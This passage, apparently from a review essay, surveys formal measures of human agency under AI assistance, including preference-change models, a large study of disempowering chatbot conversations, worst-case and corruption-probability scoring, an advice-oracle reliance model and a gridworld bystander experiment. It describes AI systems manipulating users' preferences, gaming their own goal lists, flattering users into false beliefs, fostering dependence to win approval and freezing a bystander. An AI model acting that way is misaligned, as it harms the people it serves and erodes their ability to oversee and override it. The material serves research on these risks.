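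They hope the goals can come from large language models, which contain a lot of information about what people generally want. This would avoid collecting data about what each individual might want, but it would tend to favour common goals. Someone with unusual aims could lose the ability to pursue them without any change in her score, because the list of goals never included them.

The problem is more serious if the AI system can influence the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate sets of goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write that a robot maximising this kind of objective can game the choice of its goals. They have announced a companion manuscript about this failure and an architectural change that would repair it.

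The table suggests how such gaming could work. A system that had already decided to lock three rooms could describe room 1 in more and more ways and count each description as a new goal. Her measured power would rise each time, even though nothing in the corridor had changed. Fixing the list of goals before the system acts would prevent this, but the list would gradually become outdated as people developed new goals.

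Weighting goals by how likely the person is to have them would give invented goals almost no weight. Heitzig and Potham mention this as a middle way between a robot that ignores people's actual goals and one that tries to satisfy them. Suppose the assistant gives room 1 a weight of $q$ and divides the rest among the other rooms. With $\zeta = 2$, the weighted sum is $q$ under DELIVER and 0.81 under OPEN, so the assistant locks the rooms if $q$ is above 0.81. In the learning-free setting, it knows that she wants room 1, so $q$ is 1. The measure can protect the other rooms only if it gives enough weight to goals the assistant knows she does not have.

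## What if the AI changes what the person wants?

If an assistant's actions change a person's preferences, "what she wants" becomes an ambiguous standard. It could mean what she wanted before the assistant acted, what she wants at each moment, what she wants at the end, or what she would want after careful reflection.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. When she later tells it to disregard this and order fast food, it must either go against her earlier instructions or override her current ones. In a more troubling version, the assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. It soothes her, and she eats badly and is sincerely content, although her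 earlier self would have been horrified.

Christiano's definition of intent alignment does not settle what the assistant should do, because it does not specify when the person's wants count.

### A model in which preferences change

Carroll and colleagues add one ingredient to the usual model of an AI system acting over many steps. Besides the state of the world $s$, there is a parameter $\theta$ for the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how she evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. A single rule,

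$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next state of the person after the AI takes action $a_t$. The same event can therefore get different scores from the same person at different times.

In this model, the AI system influences a person's preferences if they are likely to develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. This definition covers teaching, manipulation and unintended side effects. It requires specifying what "doing nothing" means, which is hard for a system such as a news feed that always has to show something.

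The model assumes that the AI knows all the reward functions and how they change, so it is a version of the learning-free setting. Carroll and colleagues think this strengthens their conclusion.

A modeller can treat the person's preferences as one more fact about the world and let the reward depend on them, but must still decide whether to score today's action by today's preferences, yesterday's or tomorrow's. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen a standard, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a fixed reward function, provided that each state records the whole history. Because this holds for any standard, it doesn't help the modeller choose among them.

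### Which Bob should the AI satisfy?

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. His two outlooks give opposite scores to the system's actions:

| Bob's outlook | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
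| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts with his original outlook and the AI acts three times. We can compare never showing him conspiracy theories with always showing them.

| Standard | Never show | Always show | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 30 | −300 | never |
| Current preferences at each step | 30 | 100 | always |
| Final preferences | 30 | 300 | always |
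| Reflective preferences, if these match the original Bob's | 30 | −300 | never |
| Reflective preferences, if these match the conspiracy theorist's | −300 | 300 | always |

If each showing is judged by Bob's preferences at the time, the first scores −100 and the other two score 100 each, because by then he is a conspiracy theorist. If all three are judged by his final preferences, each scores 100. The reflective standard, which Carroll and colleagues call "privileged reward", uses the one reward function that someone considers correct, such as one that represents Bob's informed values. This standard is only as good as the judgement about which preferences those are, and it may describe an ideal state of mind that no real person ever reaches.

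Most of us would say the AI should leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want the nudges while she is tired. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wants them, even for times when she is tired. A rule that uses only the numbers must treat Diana and Bob the same way, although many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

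Carroll and colleagues do not insist that nudging Diana is right, since it may be paternalistic. They also accept that a fuller description might distinguish the two cases, but they doubt that anyone could in practice get all the relevant information from people and express it as rewards.

### How each standard goes wrong

Using people's initial preferences can keep them as they are, though it seems safe in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy the current preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Updating its model of his preferences later might not help, because by then he may repeat the preferences it has reinforced.

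Optimizing for a person's initial preferences can also lead an AI system to change that person. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition motivates him to start, and he then finds that he hates the life. The assistant keeps encouraging him anyway, because its score depends only on his original ambition and would stay the same however unhappy he became.

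Using current preferences rewards an AI system for changing people whenever the change eventually raises its total score. In Bob's case, always showing conspiracy theories scores $100H - 200$ over $H$ steps, while doing nothing scores $10H$, so converting him scores higher from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a class of models with two possible outlooks and a one-way change between them. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

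A system that looked only one step ahead would leave the original Bob alone, but looking ahead so little can create other problems. For example, a recommender system with a short horizon would choose clickbait because it gets more attention now, whereas one with a longer horizon would also take into account that clickbait makes users think less of the recommendations later.

Judging the AI by the person's final preferences gives it the most freedom to manipulate. Even with a single step, converting Bob scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this standard with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots in which people rate responses after reading them. A response can earn a good rating by flattering the reader or hiding information.

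Three of their other standards use inaction as a baseline. Under one, each step is judged by the preferences the person would have had without the AI. This allows people to develop, but not to improve with the AI's help, and it would still push Derek into poetry. Under another, the AI satisfies the person's current preferences as fully as possible but must not influence how they develop. This would stop tutors and therapists from doing much of what people want from them.

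The most cautious standard accepts a policy $\pi$ only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about considers it at least as good as inaction:

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \geq \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

Here $\mathrm{EU}_\theta$ is the expected total reward according to $R_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. The AI must choose an acceptable policy that it cannot improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. The original Bob has a veto under this standard, but so does the tired Diana. In four of the paper's five examples, the standard recommends the default action.

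In the fifth example, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always falls one short of his target. An AI system can persuade him to aim for three, and so drink two, by making him more anxious about dehydration. The standard recommends this because none of his possible selves prefers that the AI do nothing. It takes into account each self's preferences about the result but has no separate test for the method.

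Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight standards they consider either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They don't prove that no standard could work, and they judge the examples partly by their own intuitions. Their model also can't directly represent a preference about how one's preferences change. Alice's first request was close to such a preference, since she was trying to decide in advance which of her later wishes should count. A model that included these preferences might distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones, though Alice could change her mind about which changes are welcome.

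### Leaving every door open

Measures of options and attainable goals seem to avoid these difficulties, because they do not depend on what the person actually wants. An assistant that maximises her empowerment gains nothing by making her easier to please. This is an advantage over aiming to satisfy her current or final preferences.

But the assistant also has no reason to leave her preferences alone. Suppose it repairs all four doors, as under OPEN, and persuades her never to want rooms 2, 3 or 4. Her empowerment is still 1.8 bits and her individual power still 1.70 bits, although she will now always walk to room 1.

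Some kinds of deception would lower individual power. If the assistant convinced her that the door of room 3 was locked, she would not try it even when she wanted to be there. Her capability for that room would fall to 0 and her power to 1.28 bits. Telling her that room 3 was dull would not lower her power, because the measure does not depend on how likely she is to have each goal.

We could instead calculate goal revelation from the wishes she is likely to have. It would fall from 1.8 bits to 0 once she always wanted room 1, because an observer would learn nothing by watching her. But it would also fall to 0 if she had visited all four rooms and decided for herself that she liked room 1 best. The calculation uses only how varied her wishes are, so it can't distinguish a preference she formed herself from one the AI implanted.

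The gap matters more if the assistant has a second aim. Suppose the door of room 1 works perfectly, the others work 90% of the time, and she is equally likely to want any room. She then gets the room she wants 92.5% of the time. An assistant that had to maximise her satisfaction without reducing her options could follow that rule and still raise this to 100% by persuading her always to want room 1.

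### Are her judgements her own?

A different approach asks whether a person's beliefs, judgements and actions are really hers. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that:

1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. her value judgements are inauthentic, meaning that they do not reflect her own values;
3. her actions, or those that others take on her behalf, do not fit her values.

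They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead her to believe the forest is degraded scrubland. She might instead know the facts but give in to pressure to put economic needs first. Or she might judge the matter by her own values but, short of time, let the assistant draft a public comment that misstates her position.

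In the last case, she could still have written her own comment. Sharma and colleagues therefore say that situational disempowerment concerns outcomes, not capacities. Losing a skill is not disempowering by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no more disempowered than before. Even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts from his own values. They blur the distinction somewhat by also writing that what matters is "the capacity to sense, evaluate, and respond".

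Applied to the corridor, this definition and the measures of options often disagree:

| What the assistant does | Empowerment | Individual power | Situationally disempowered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DELIVER; she knows about it, and it fits her values | 0 bits | 0 bits | no |
| DELIVER on a moving floor; she thinks she is walking | 0 bits | 0 bits | yes |
| OPEN; it falsely tells her that rooms 2 to 4 are empty | 1.8 bits | 1.70 bits | yes |
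| OPEN; it truthfully tells her that rooms 2 to 4 are empty | 1.8 bits | 1.70 bits | no |

The lie does not change the measures of options, and the locked doors do not count as situational disempowerment under its definition. An assistant that only protected her options, or only avoided situational disempowerment, could still leave her much less able to choose goals and achieve them.

The definition also depends on her values not changing. Sharma and colleagues define values as deep principles that guide a person across many situations, and they think each person must discover these for herself. The definition helps when an assistant talks her into a judgement that her values do not support. But if years of conversation changed her values, her new judgements would reflect the new values, and we would again have to decide which version of her to use as the standard.

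### What 1.5 million conversations show

Sharma and colleagues applied their definition to about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic. The researchers could rarely tell from the transcripts what a user valued, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as an AI confirming a delusion or a user handing over moral decisions.

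One Claude model removed conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. A stronger Claude model then rated each kind of potential in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user saying a message "wasn't me".

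| Kind of distortion | Example of severe potential | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs of actual harm, share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | the AI confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | the user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
| Actions | the user hands over decisions in many areas of life | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

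Anthropic puts the highest of the severe rates at roughly 1 conversation in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, that would be about 76,000 conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

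Users often took an active part. The AI most commonly distorted beliefs by flattering users and agreeing with them, and it rarely invented facts. Users asked whether they were right, got an emphatic yes and built on it. They also asked for value judgements about partners and relatives, and the AI called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking what the user cared about. Some users sent messages the AI had written for them and immediately regretted it. This looks more like two parties reinforcing each other than an AI steering people towards convenient preferences.

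The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was also above average where there were signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average where there were signs of distorted value judgements or actions, probably because these signs often included regret.

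We would expect this pattern if people judge an influence after it has changed them. A user who comes to believe in a conspiracy is pleased with the assistant that confirmed it, much as the converted Bob approves of his conversion. Such ratings record only the preferences users end up with. But the ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a robust wish to defer to someone else.

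A system trained on such ratings might therefore learn to distort. To test this, Sharma and colleagues used a preference model, which predicts how highly people will rate a response and is used in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and used the model to choose among up to 32 responses to each. Choosing from more responses barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so this model neither strongly rewarded disempowerment nor discouraged it.

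In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, including within the highest-risk areas. The causes are unclear. Different users may be leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

The rates are rough. In a check of 350 cases, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a person's labels, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level in every case except the severe ones. The screening step also missed just over a tenth of the relevant conversations. The estimates of actual harm are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice never return to say so.

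More importantly, the study looked at each conversation separately, so it could detect a user accepting a verdict about her partner, but not whether she came to want different things from relationships over a year. The results are good evidence that people sometimes give up their own judgement to an AI system and like it at the time, but they provide little information about how often AI systems change what people want in the long run.

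### Teaching or manipulation?

A good teacher also changes what people want. Someone who learns to enjoy chess or poetry gains preferences that her earlier self could not fully understand. An objective that protects agency should permit this but rule out what happens to Bob.

The formal definition of influence in Carroll and colleagues' paper makes no such distinction, and a hard limit on how far an AI system may nudge people's values would restrict both equally. Their most cautious standard separates acceptable from unacceptable influence by whether every version of the person is at least as well off. Frightening someone can pass this test, while a lesson can fail it if an earlier self would rather have stayed as she was. If good results were enough to justify influence, an AI system might also be justified in choosing people's goals for them. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human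 agency*, Mitelut and colleagues consider it feasible that such a system would do more for well-being than one that pursues the goals people choose.

Sharma and colleagues consider it acceptable to change someone's behaviour if she sees the world accurately and acts on her own values. They also rate how much an assistant distorts the user's value judgements. The rating is lowest when the assistant offers several perspectives and helps the user work out what she cares about, and higher when it acts as the judge of right and wrong.

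Carey and Everitt's notion of corrigibility rules out inappropriate influence on the person who gives the instructions, so it needs a definition of "inappropriate". One possible test is whether she would still tell the system to stop whenever carrying on would harm her. This would allow the system to teach her to recognise danger, but not to flatter her until she stopped objecting. The test is easier to satisfy than one that covers all her preferences, but someone still has to decide what counts as harm. If the system had changed what she minds, she might disagree with her earlier self about that too.

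Asking for consent sometimes helps. When she has energy, Diana could ask the trainer to ignore the protests she makes when tired, as Alice did with her diet. But this gives one version of a person authority over another, and people cannot always give informed consent to an education that will change what they value.

We can draw part of the line without a theory of good reasons, starting with false claims. If the conspiracy theories are false, accuracy distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, even though the rewards are identical. But an assistant could also mislead someone with true statements, for instance by describing only the best features of room 1 and only the worst features of the others.

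To catch this, we could ask whether the same method could have led her to a different conclusion. An assistant that described the rooms selectively could have made her want room 3 just as easily by choosing different details. Her new wish would then depend on the assistant's aim and hardly at all on the rooms. If the assistant let her explore all four, her wish would depend much more on what she found there. In a model, we could estimate how much her wishes depend on the assistant's aim by varying that aim while keeping the rooms the same. We wouldn't need to decide which room she ought to want.

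The test works less well when no fact about the world would settle the matter. Derek may know exactly what a poet's life is like and still have to decide whether poetry is worth being unhappy for. He thinks it is before he starts, but changes his mind afterwards. An assistant could give him honest accounts from poets who regret their choice and poets who don't, but it would have to decide how many of each to include, and that depends on which reasons should matter to him.

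## Does agency count if the AI could take it away?

Suppose the assistant repairs all four doors, as under OPEN, but keeps a key that can lock them at any time. It does not intend to use the key. In another corridor, the doors work equally well and nobody can lock them. In both corridors, the person reaches whichever room she chooses with probability 0.9, so her empowerment is 1.8 bits and her individual power is 1.70 bits.

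The scores agree because both measures hold the assistant's policy fixed while varying what she does. A threat that the assistant would carry out can still lower her score. If the assistant planned to lock every door once she entered room 3, she could not visit room 3 today and room 2 tomorrow. This would lower her score if the list of goals covered both days. The scores leave out only power that the assistant would never use, whatever she did.

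Pettit's conception of freedom, non-domination, is largely about this unused power. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies his 1996 definition of domination to AI. The assistant dominates her under that definition if it could lock the doors "with impunity and at will".

### Scoring the worst case

One repair is to score each goal by the most harmful policy the assistant could adopt. If $\Pi$ is the set of policies open to the assistant, the person's worst-case capability for goal $g$ is

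$$C^g_{\text{worst}}(s) = \min_{\pi_r \in \Pi} C^g(s;\pi_r).$$

If nobody can lock the doors, this is still 0.9 for each room. If the assistant holds the key, it is 0 for every room, and her individual power falls to minus infinity. An assistant that maximised the worst-case score would destroy the key, as long as it could not make another.

*Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) makes a similar comparison in economics. It considers the menu of outcomes a person can bring about, given what everyone else prefers. One arrangement gives her more freedom than a second if, whatever other people prefer, her menu includes everything the second would offer, and sometimes more. If the doors never stick and the assistant wants them open, she has all four rooms whether or not it holds the key. But if it wants them locked, she has only the corridor when it holds the key, so she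 has more freedom when the assistant doesn't hold it.

Basteck and Lojkine also connect freedom with welfare. They study arrangements in which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences, and assume that any outcome might be the person's favourite. Under these conditions, one arrangement gives her at least as much freedom as another exactly when it leaves her at least as well off in every possible case. Her satisfaction could therefore show that the key matters, but only if we also considered how satisfied she would be with an unkind assistant.

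*Beyond Ability* (2026) gives a yes-or-no version in coalition logic, which describes what groups can bring about no matter what others do. A group has "full control" over a statement if it can make the statement true and can make it false. If the door always opened and there were no key, the person would have full control over whether she was in room 3. If the assistant had the key, she could stay out but could not be sure of getting in.

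The result can depend on whether we find the worst case for each goal separately or for all goals together. Suppose the assistant could lock only three of the four doors at a time. Any room might be among the three, so her worst-case capability for each room, taken separately, is 0. But no single policy locks all four doors, so even the policy that leaves her with the least power gives her a 0.9 chance at one room, and her power is −0.30 bits. Scoring each goal separately makes sense if the assistant knows which room she wants and could act against it, as in the learning-free setting.

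The larger difficulty is deciding what belongs in $\Pi$. A very capable assistant could probably make a key at any time. The worst case would then be the same whether it chose OPEN or DELIVER, so leaving the doors open would not improve its score. The worst-case score is useful only if the assistant can bind itself or something outside its control limits what it can do.

### Assuming a small chance of failure

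Heitzig and Potham describe a milder repair in an appendix. The modeller can add a chance at each step that the robot stops working, temporarily or permanently, which should discourage it from making people depend too much on its presence. The modeller can also add a chance that the robot becomes permanently corrupted, after which the calculation reverses the sign of human power and the robot tries to minimise that power instead of increasing it. A robot planning with this model has to account for the possibility that it will turn against people, even if it never does.

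We can apply a simplified version to the four-room example by including a 5% chance of failure in the capabilities. If a hostile assistant would lock every door, a person facing the key has a capability of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 for each room. Her individual power is $\log_2(4 \times 0.855^2)$, or 1.55 bits.

The table also includes an assistant that has no key but must operate the doors each time. Without its help, the doors stick half the time, as they did before.

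| Arrangement | Policy fixed | Worst case | 5% chance that it stops working | 5% chance that it turns hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors repaired, nobody can lock them | 1.70 bits | 1.70 bits | 1.70 bits | 1.70 bits |
| Doors repaired, assistant has a key | 1.70 bits | minus infinity | 1.70 bits | 1.55 bits |
| Assistant works the doors each time | 1.70 bits | 0 bits | 1.63 bits | 1.63 bits |

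If the modeller assumes that the assistant might stop working, the score for dependence falls but the score for the key doesn't, because a broken assistant would leave the doors open. To count the key as a loss, the modeller has to assume that the assistant might misuse it. Heitzig and Potham also mention a robot that starts acting at random. If an assistant that did this locked all the doors half the time, the score for the key would be 1.62 bits.

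Unlike the worst-case score, this one allows trade-offs. If keeping the key let the assistant free jammed locks and raised the doors' reliability to 0.95, it would keep the key as long as its assumed chance of turning hostile was below about 5.3%. The choice therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate for a very capable AI system. The risk also grows with the time horizon. With a 1% chance of permanent corruption at each step, an assistant that kept the key would have a 63% chance of being hostile after 100 steps.

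### An adviser that can only talk

An AI system that can only give advice may still be able to dominate people. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies such an "oracle" and argues that a person's freedom to ignore it can weaken with use. Someone might start by checking an assistant's driving directions, stop because they are usually right, and a year later be unable to find the way alone. Her goals have not changed, but she has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

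In the model, a number $\varepsilon_t$ between 0 and 1 gives the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice at step $t$. With probability $1-\varepsilon_t$ she does what she would have done anyway, and with probability $\varepsilon_t$ she does what the message directs. Her reliance then changes:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

Here $\delta$ is the rate at which reliance fades, and $\eta(m_t)$ is how strongly the message $m_t$ encourages reliance. Flattering or engaging messages have a high $\eta$. The factor $1-\varepsilon_t$ slows the growth of reliance as it approaches 1.

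Oberman measures the person's power by what she can guarantee herself. For a utility function $u$, this is the best result she can secure if the oracle sends the worst possible messages:

$$W_u(x,\varepsilon) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\,V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon).$$

Here $x$ is the state of her task, $\pi$ is her policy, $\sigma$ is the oracle's, and $V$ is the resulting discounted value. The calculation holds $\varepsilon$ at its present level. To make Pettit's conception quantitative, Oberman takes the minimum over messages, including ones the oracle would never send.

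For example, suppose the person in the corridor follows spoken directions 30% of the time, and the doors work 90% of the time. A helpful adviser always directs her to the room she wants, so she gets there with probability 0.9. The most harmful adviser would send her elsewhere whenever she followed its directions. She can therefore guarantee only a 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 probability of reaching any given room, which reduces her individual power from 1.70 bits to 0.67.

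The model compares her position with what she could have attained at the start without the oracle. The resulting disempowerment index has three parts:

$$\text{Dis}_t = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[V^{\text{alone}}(x_0) - V^{\text{alone}}(x_t)\right]}_{\text{displacement}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[V^{\text{alone}}(x_t) - W(x_t,\varepsilon_t)\right]}_{\text{lost guarantee}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Ben}_t\right]}_{\text{benevolence}}.$$

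Displacement, the lost guarantee and the benevolence credit are all measured with the utility function she started with. Displacement is the damage from being steered into a worse situation, which would remain even if she stopped listening to the oracle. The lost guarantee is the further utility she can no longer secure because she relies on the oracle. The benevolence credit is how much better she does with the actual oracle than with the worst one.

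The lost guarantee and the benevolence credit should be kept separate because they can cancel out. If an oracle only ever recommends what a person would have done anyway, and she follows its advice 30% of the time on a task worth 1 per round, she still gets 1 each round but can guarantee only 0.7. The lost guarantee and the benevolence credit are both 0.3, so the index is 0. As Oberman puts it, "Kindness does not restore the guarantee". Anyone concerned about domination should look at the guarantee rather than the index.

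Oberman's "echo assumption" is that the oracle can recommend anything the person could do herself, which is realistic for a chatbot. Under this assumption, relying more on the oracle never increases the value she can guarantee, whatever her utility function. The loss is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is her reliance and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, but it can be large even when reliance is low. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, she follows advice 5% of the time, and one wrong action would eliminate all future value. With the worst oracle, she would lose about 3.1 of the 10 units of value she could have had alone.

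The oracle can build up reliance without bad intentions. Oberman assumes that it maximises approval, and that people who rely on it approve of it more. In one example, a message that encourages reliance lowers the oracle's approval by 0.1 now. If the user did not rely on it before, her reliance rises by 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. If reliance does not fade, this gain totals $0.01\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds the initial loss when the discount factor $\gamma$ is above about 0.909. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the oracle encourages reliance for 64 rounds and stops when reliance reaches about 47%. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it continues until reliance reaches about 90%.

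Oberman uses the model to compare three safeguards:

- Checking the oracle once, before deployment, does not limit the loss. No message can shift her behaviour by more than her present level of reliance, so every message passes a test based on that level, even while the level rises.
- A fixed cap on reliance limits the lost guarantee but cannot undo displacement. With a cap of 5% and a possible wrong turn that is irreversible, the worst oracle would leave her only a 0.6% chance of still being in the good state after 100 rounds.
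- Wiping the oracle's memory and returning her reliance to zero after each session can remove the incentive to encourage reliance. With $\gamma = 0.95$, encouragement in the first round earns about 0.097 over a 15-round session, less than its cost of 0.1. In a 16-round session it earns about 0.102, so the oracle starts to encourage it.

The exact numbers come from chosen parameters, not from data about people. In the model, reliance depends on how engaging the messages are and never on whether the advice is good, so the person cannot learn to distrust a bad adviser. She also cannot use advice to make her own plan, for instance by inferring from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead. Oberman leaves open whether every increase in reliance would reduce her guarantee if she could. The link between reliance and approval is also an assumption. Sharma and colleagues found high ratings for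 potentially disempowering conversations, which is consistent with that link but does not measure it.

Oberman acknowledges other limits. The model leaves out changes in preferences and represents trust in many areas of life as one number. Caps and resets also reduce the help people get from good advice. The people who are supposed to enforce a cap may come to rely on the same oracle, which could then influence the cap.

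### Does a strict standard leave anyone free?

People often depend on others who could harm them. A patient under anaesthetic depends on the surgeon, and everyone on a bridge depends on its engineers. If the mere possibility of interference removed agency, hardly anyone would have agency.

Philosophers have had much the same argument about freedom. *Freedom as independence* (List and Valentini, 2016) defines freedom as the robust absence of constraints, meaning that the constraints must be absent in other possible situations too. Moen (2023) describes the extreme version, in which nobody would interfere with a person under any combination of preferences that people in the society might have.

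*The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* (Carter and Shnayderman, 2018) objects that this kind of view makes everyone unfree. Any driver could run over a pedestrian, and a napping man's wife could stab him with a kitchen knife. Like the slave of a kind master, the pedestrian and the napping man are safe only because someone else decides not to interfere.

Pettit's definition avoids most of these cases because drivers and spouses cannot kill with impunity. Carter and Shnayderman reply that someone might still seize the state and gain unchecked power over everyone. They would instead weight each possible interference by how likely it would be if the person tried to act. On this measure, a dominated person is usually less free, because masters often do interfere and because keeping a master happy rules out many combinations of actions. But a master who would almost certainly never interfere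 takes away almost no freedom.

The two repairs support opposite sides of this dispute. The worst-case score rates the surgeon as badly as the master, while a failure probability rates a sufficiently reliable master as well as a good surgeon. Neither result seems right. The surgeon differs from the master because the patient chose the operation, other doctors can review it, and a court can punish misconduct.

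### Can she take control back?

The worst-case score can include such checks if the person can respond. Suppose that when the assistant locks the doors, she can call a locksmith who removes its key and reopens them. This takes her one step, and each step of delay multiplies her capability by 0.9. Her worst-case capability is then 0.81 for each room, and her individual power is 1.39 bits instead of minus infinity. If the assistant has a 5% chance of turning hostile, the locksmith raises her power from 1.55 bits to 1.68. The check therefore raises her power under both scores, but by much more under the worst-case score.

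The check has to work in practice. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) uses central banks as an example of acceptable delegation, partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate and occasionally do. It argues that a formal right to override a superintelligent system would not be enough if people could not actually use it. Similarly, the locksmith would do little to protect the person in the corridor if she managed to call him only one time in ten, because her worst-case capability would be 0.081.

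The advice-channel model's guarantee assumes that a person's reliance on advice stays at its present level. A patient who follows her doctor's advice 90% of the time therefore scores the same whether or not she could change doctors tomorrow. This makes the model a poor guide to how people ordinarily rely on experts, though a better one to habits they don't notice.

Loss of skill can make delegation hard to reverse even when nobody prevents it. Suppose the assistant operates the doors for years, and the person's chance of opening one by herself falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Even if she can dismiss the assistant whenever she likes, her worst-case power has fallen from 0 bits to −2.64 bits. If we instead assume a 5% chance that the assistant stops working, her power falls only from 1.63 bits to 1.58 bits, so a calculation that uses a small failure probability barely reflects the loss.

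Depending on the baseline, her loss of skill can count as a success for the assistant. If we measure the assistant's contribution as the difference between her chances with its help and without it, the contribution grows from 0.4 to 0.7 as she forgets how to open the doors. Oberman avoids this by always comparing her with the person she was at the start. But the model also assumes that she keeps her original skills, so it overstates what she could still do alone. Oberman concedes that neither a cap nor a reset would prevent the loss of skill, since wiping the assistant's memory does not bring back the person's skills.

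## Whose agency counts when people's options conflict?

If a second person also uses the corridor, the assistant may widen one person's options by narrowing the other's, even if it isn't designed to harm anyone. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet.

### Helping the user at a bystander's expense

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates this problem on a 5-by-5 grid with walls and boxes that get in people's way. A user and a bystander each earn a point whenever they reach a goal square, and their next goal then appears elsewhere. The assistant can move boxes and is rewarded during training only for helping the user.

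One version of the assistant maximises the user's empowerment without knowing anyone's goal, and the other helps her reach her current goal. Yang and colleagues call the second objective "goal inference", but according to their appendix, the assistant can observe the user's goal. This version is therefore close to an intent-aligned assistant in the learning-free setting, except that it had to learn its policy by trial and error.

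The researchers define the bystander's loss as

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A).$$

Here $J_B$ is the bystander's empowerment summed over an episode, with later steps discounted, $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant's policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy of an assistant that acts at random. Empowerment is the amount of information that the bystander's next move, if picked at random, gives about her position three steps later. The estimate assumes that everyone else also moves at random during those steps, so it would miss a threat that the assistant had not yet carried out.

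The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 random layouts for each level of ability.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box at any time | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

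In the first two rows, the differences between the objectives could easily be due to chance. In the last row, the objective makes a large difference. The goal-directed assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated her movements as interference. The other assistant assumes that the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's empowerment, so the calculation already accounts for some disturbance and gives the assistant less reason to freeze her.

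The paper concludes that disempowerment is a general phenomenon, but most of these rates are weak evidence for that. It counts any loss as disempowerment, however small. An assistant that helped the bystander as often as it harmed her would score 50%, and only the 96% rate is far above that.

The rates also depend on the baseline, which here is an assistant that acts at random. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner, trapped by a box, and the assistant leaves the box alone because moving it would not help the user. She counts as disempowered because a random assistant would sometimes free her. She would not count as disempowered if the researchers had compared the assistant with one that did nothing. In another layout, she would count as disempowered under either baseline, because the assistant pushes boxes towards her goal, cannot pull them back, and then stands on the goal for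 the rest of the episode.

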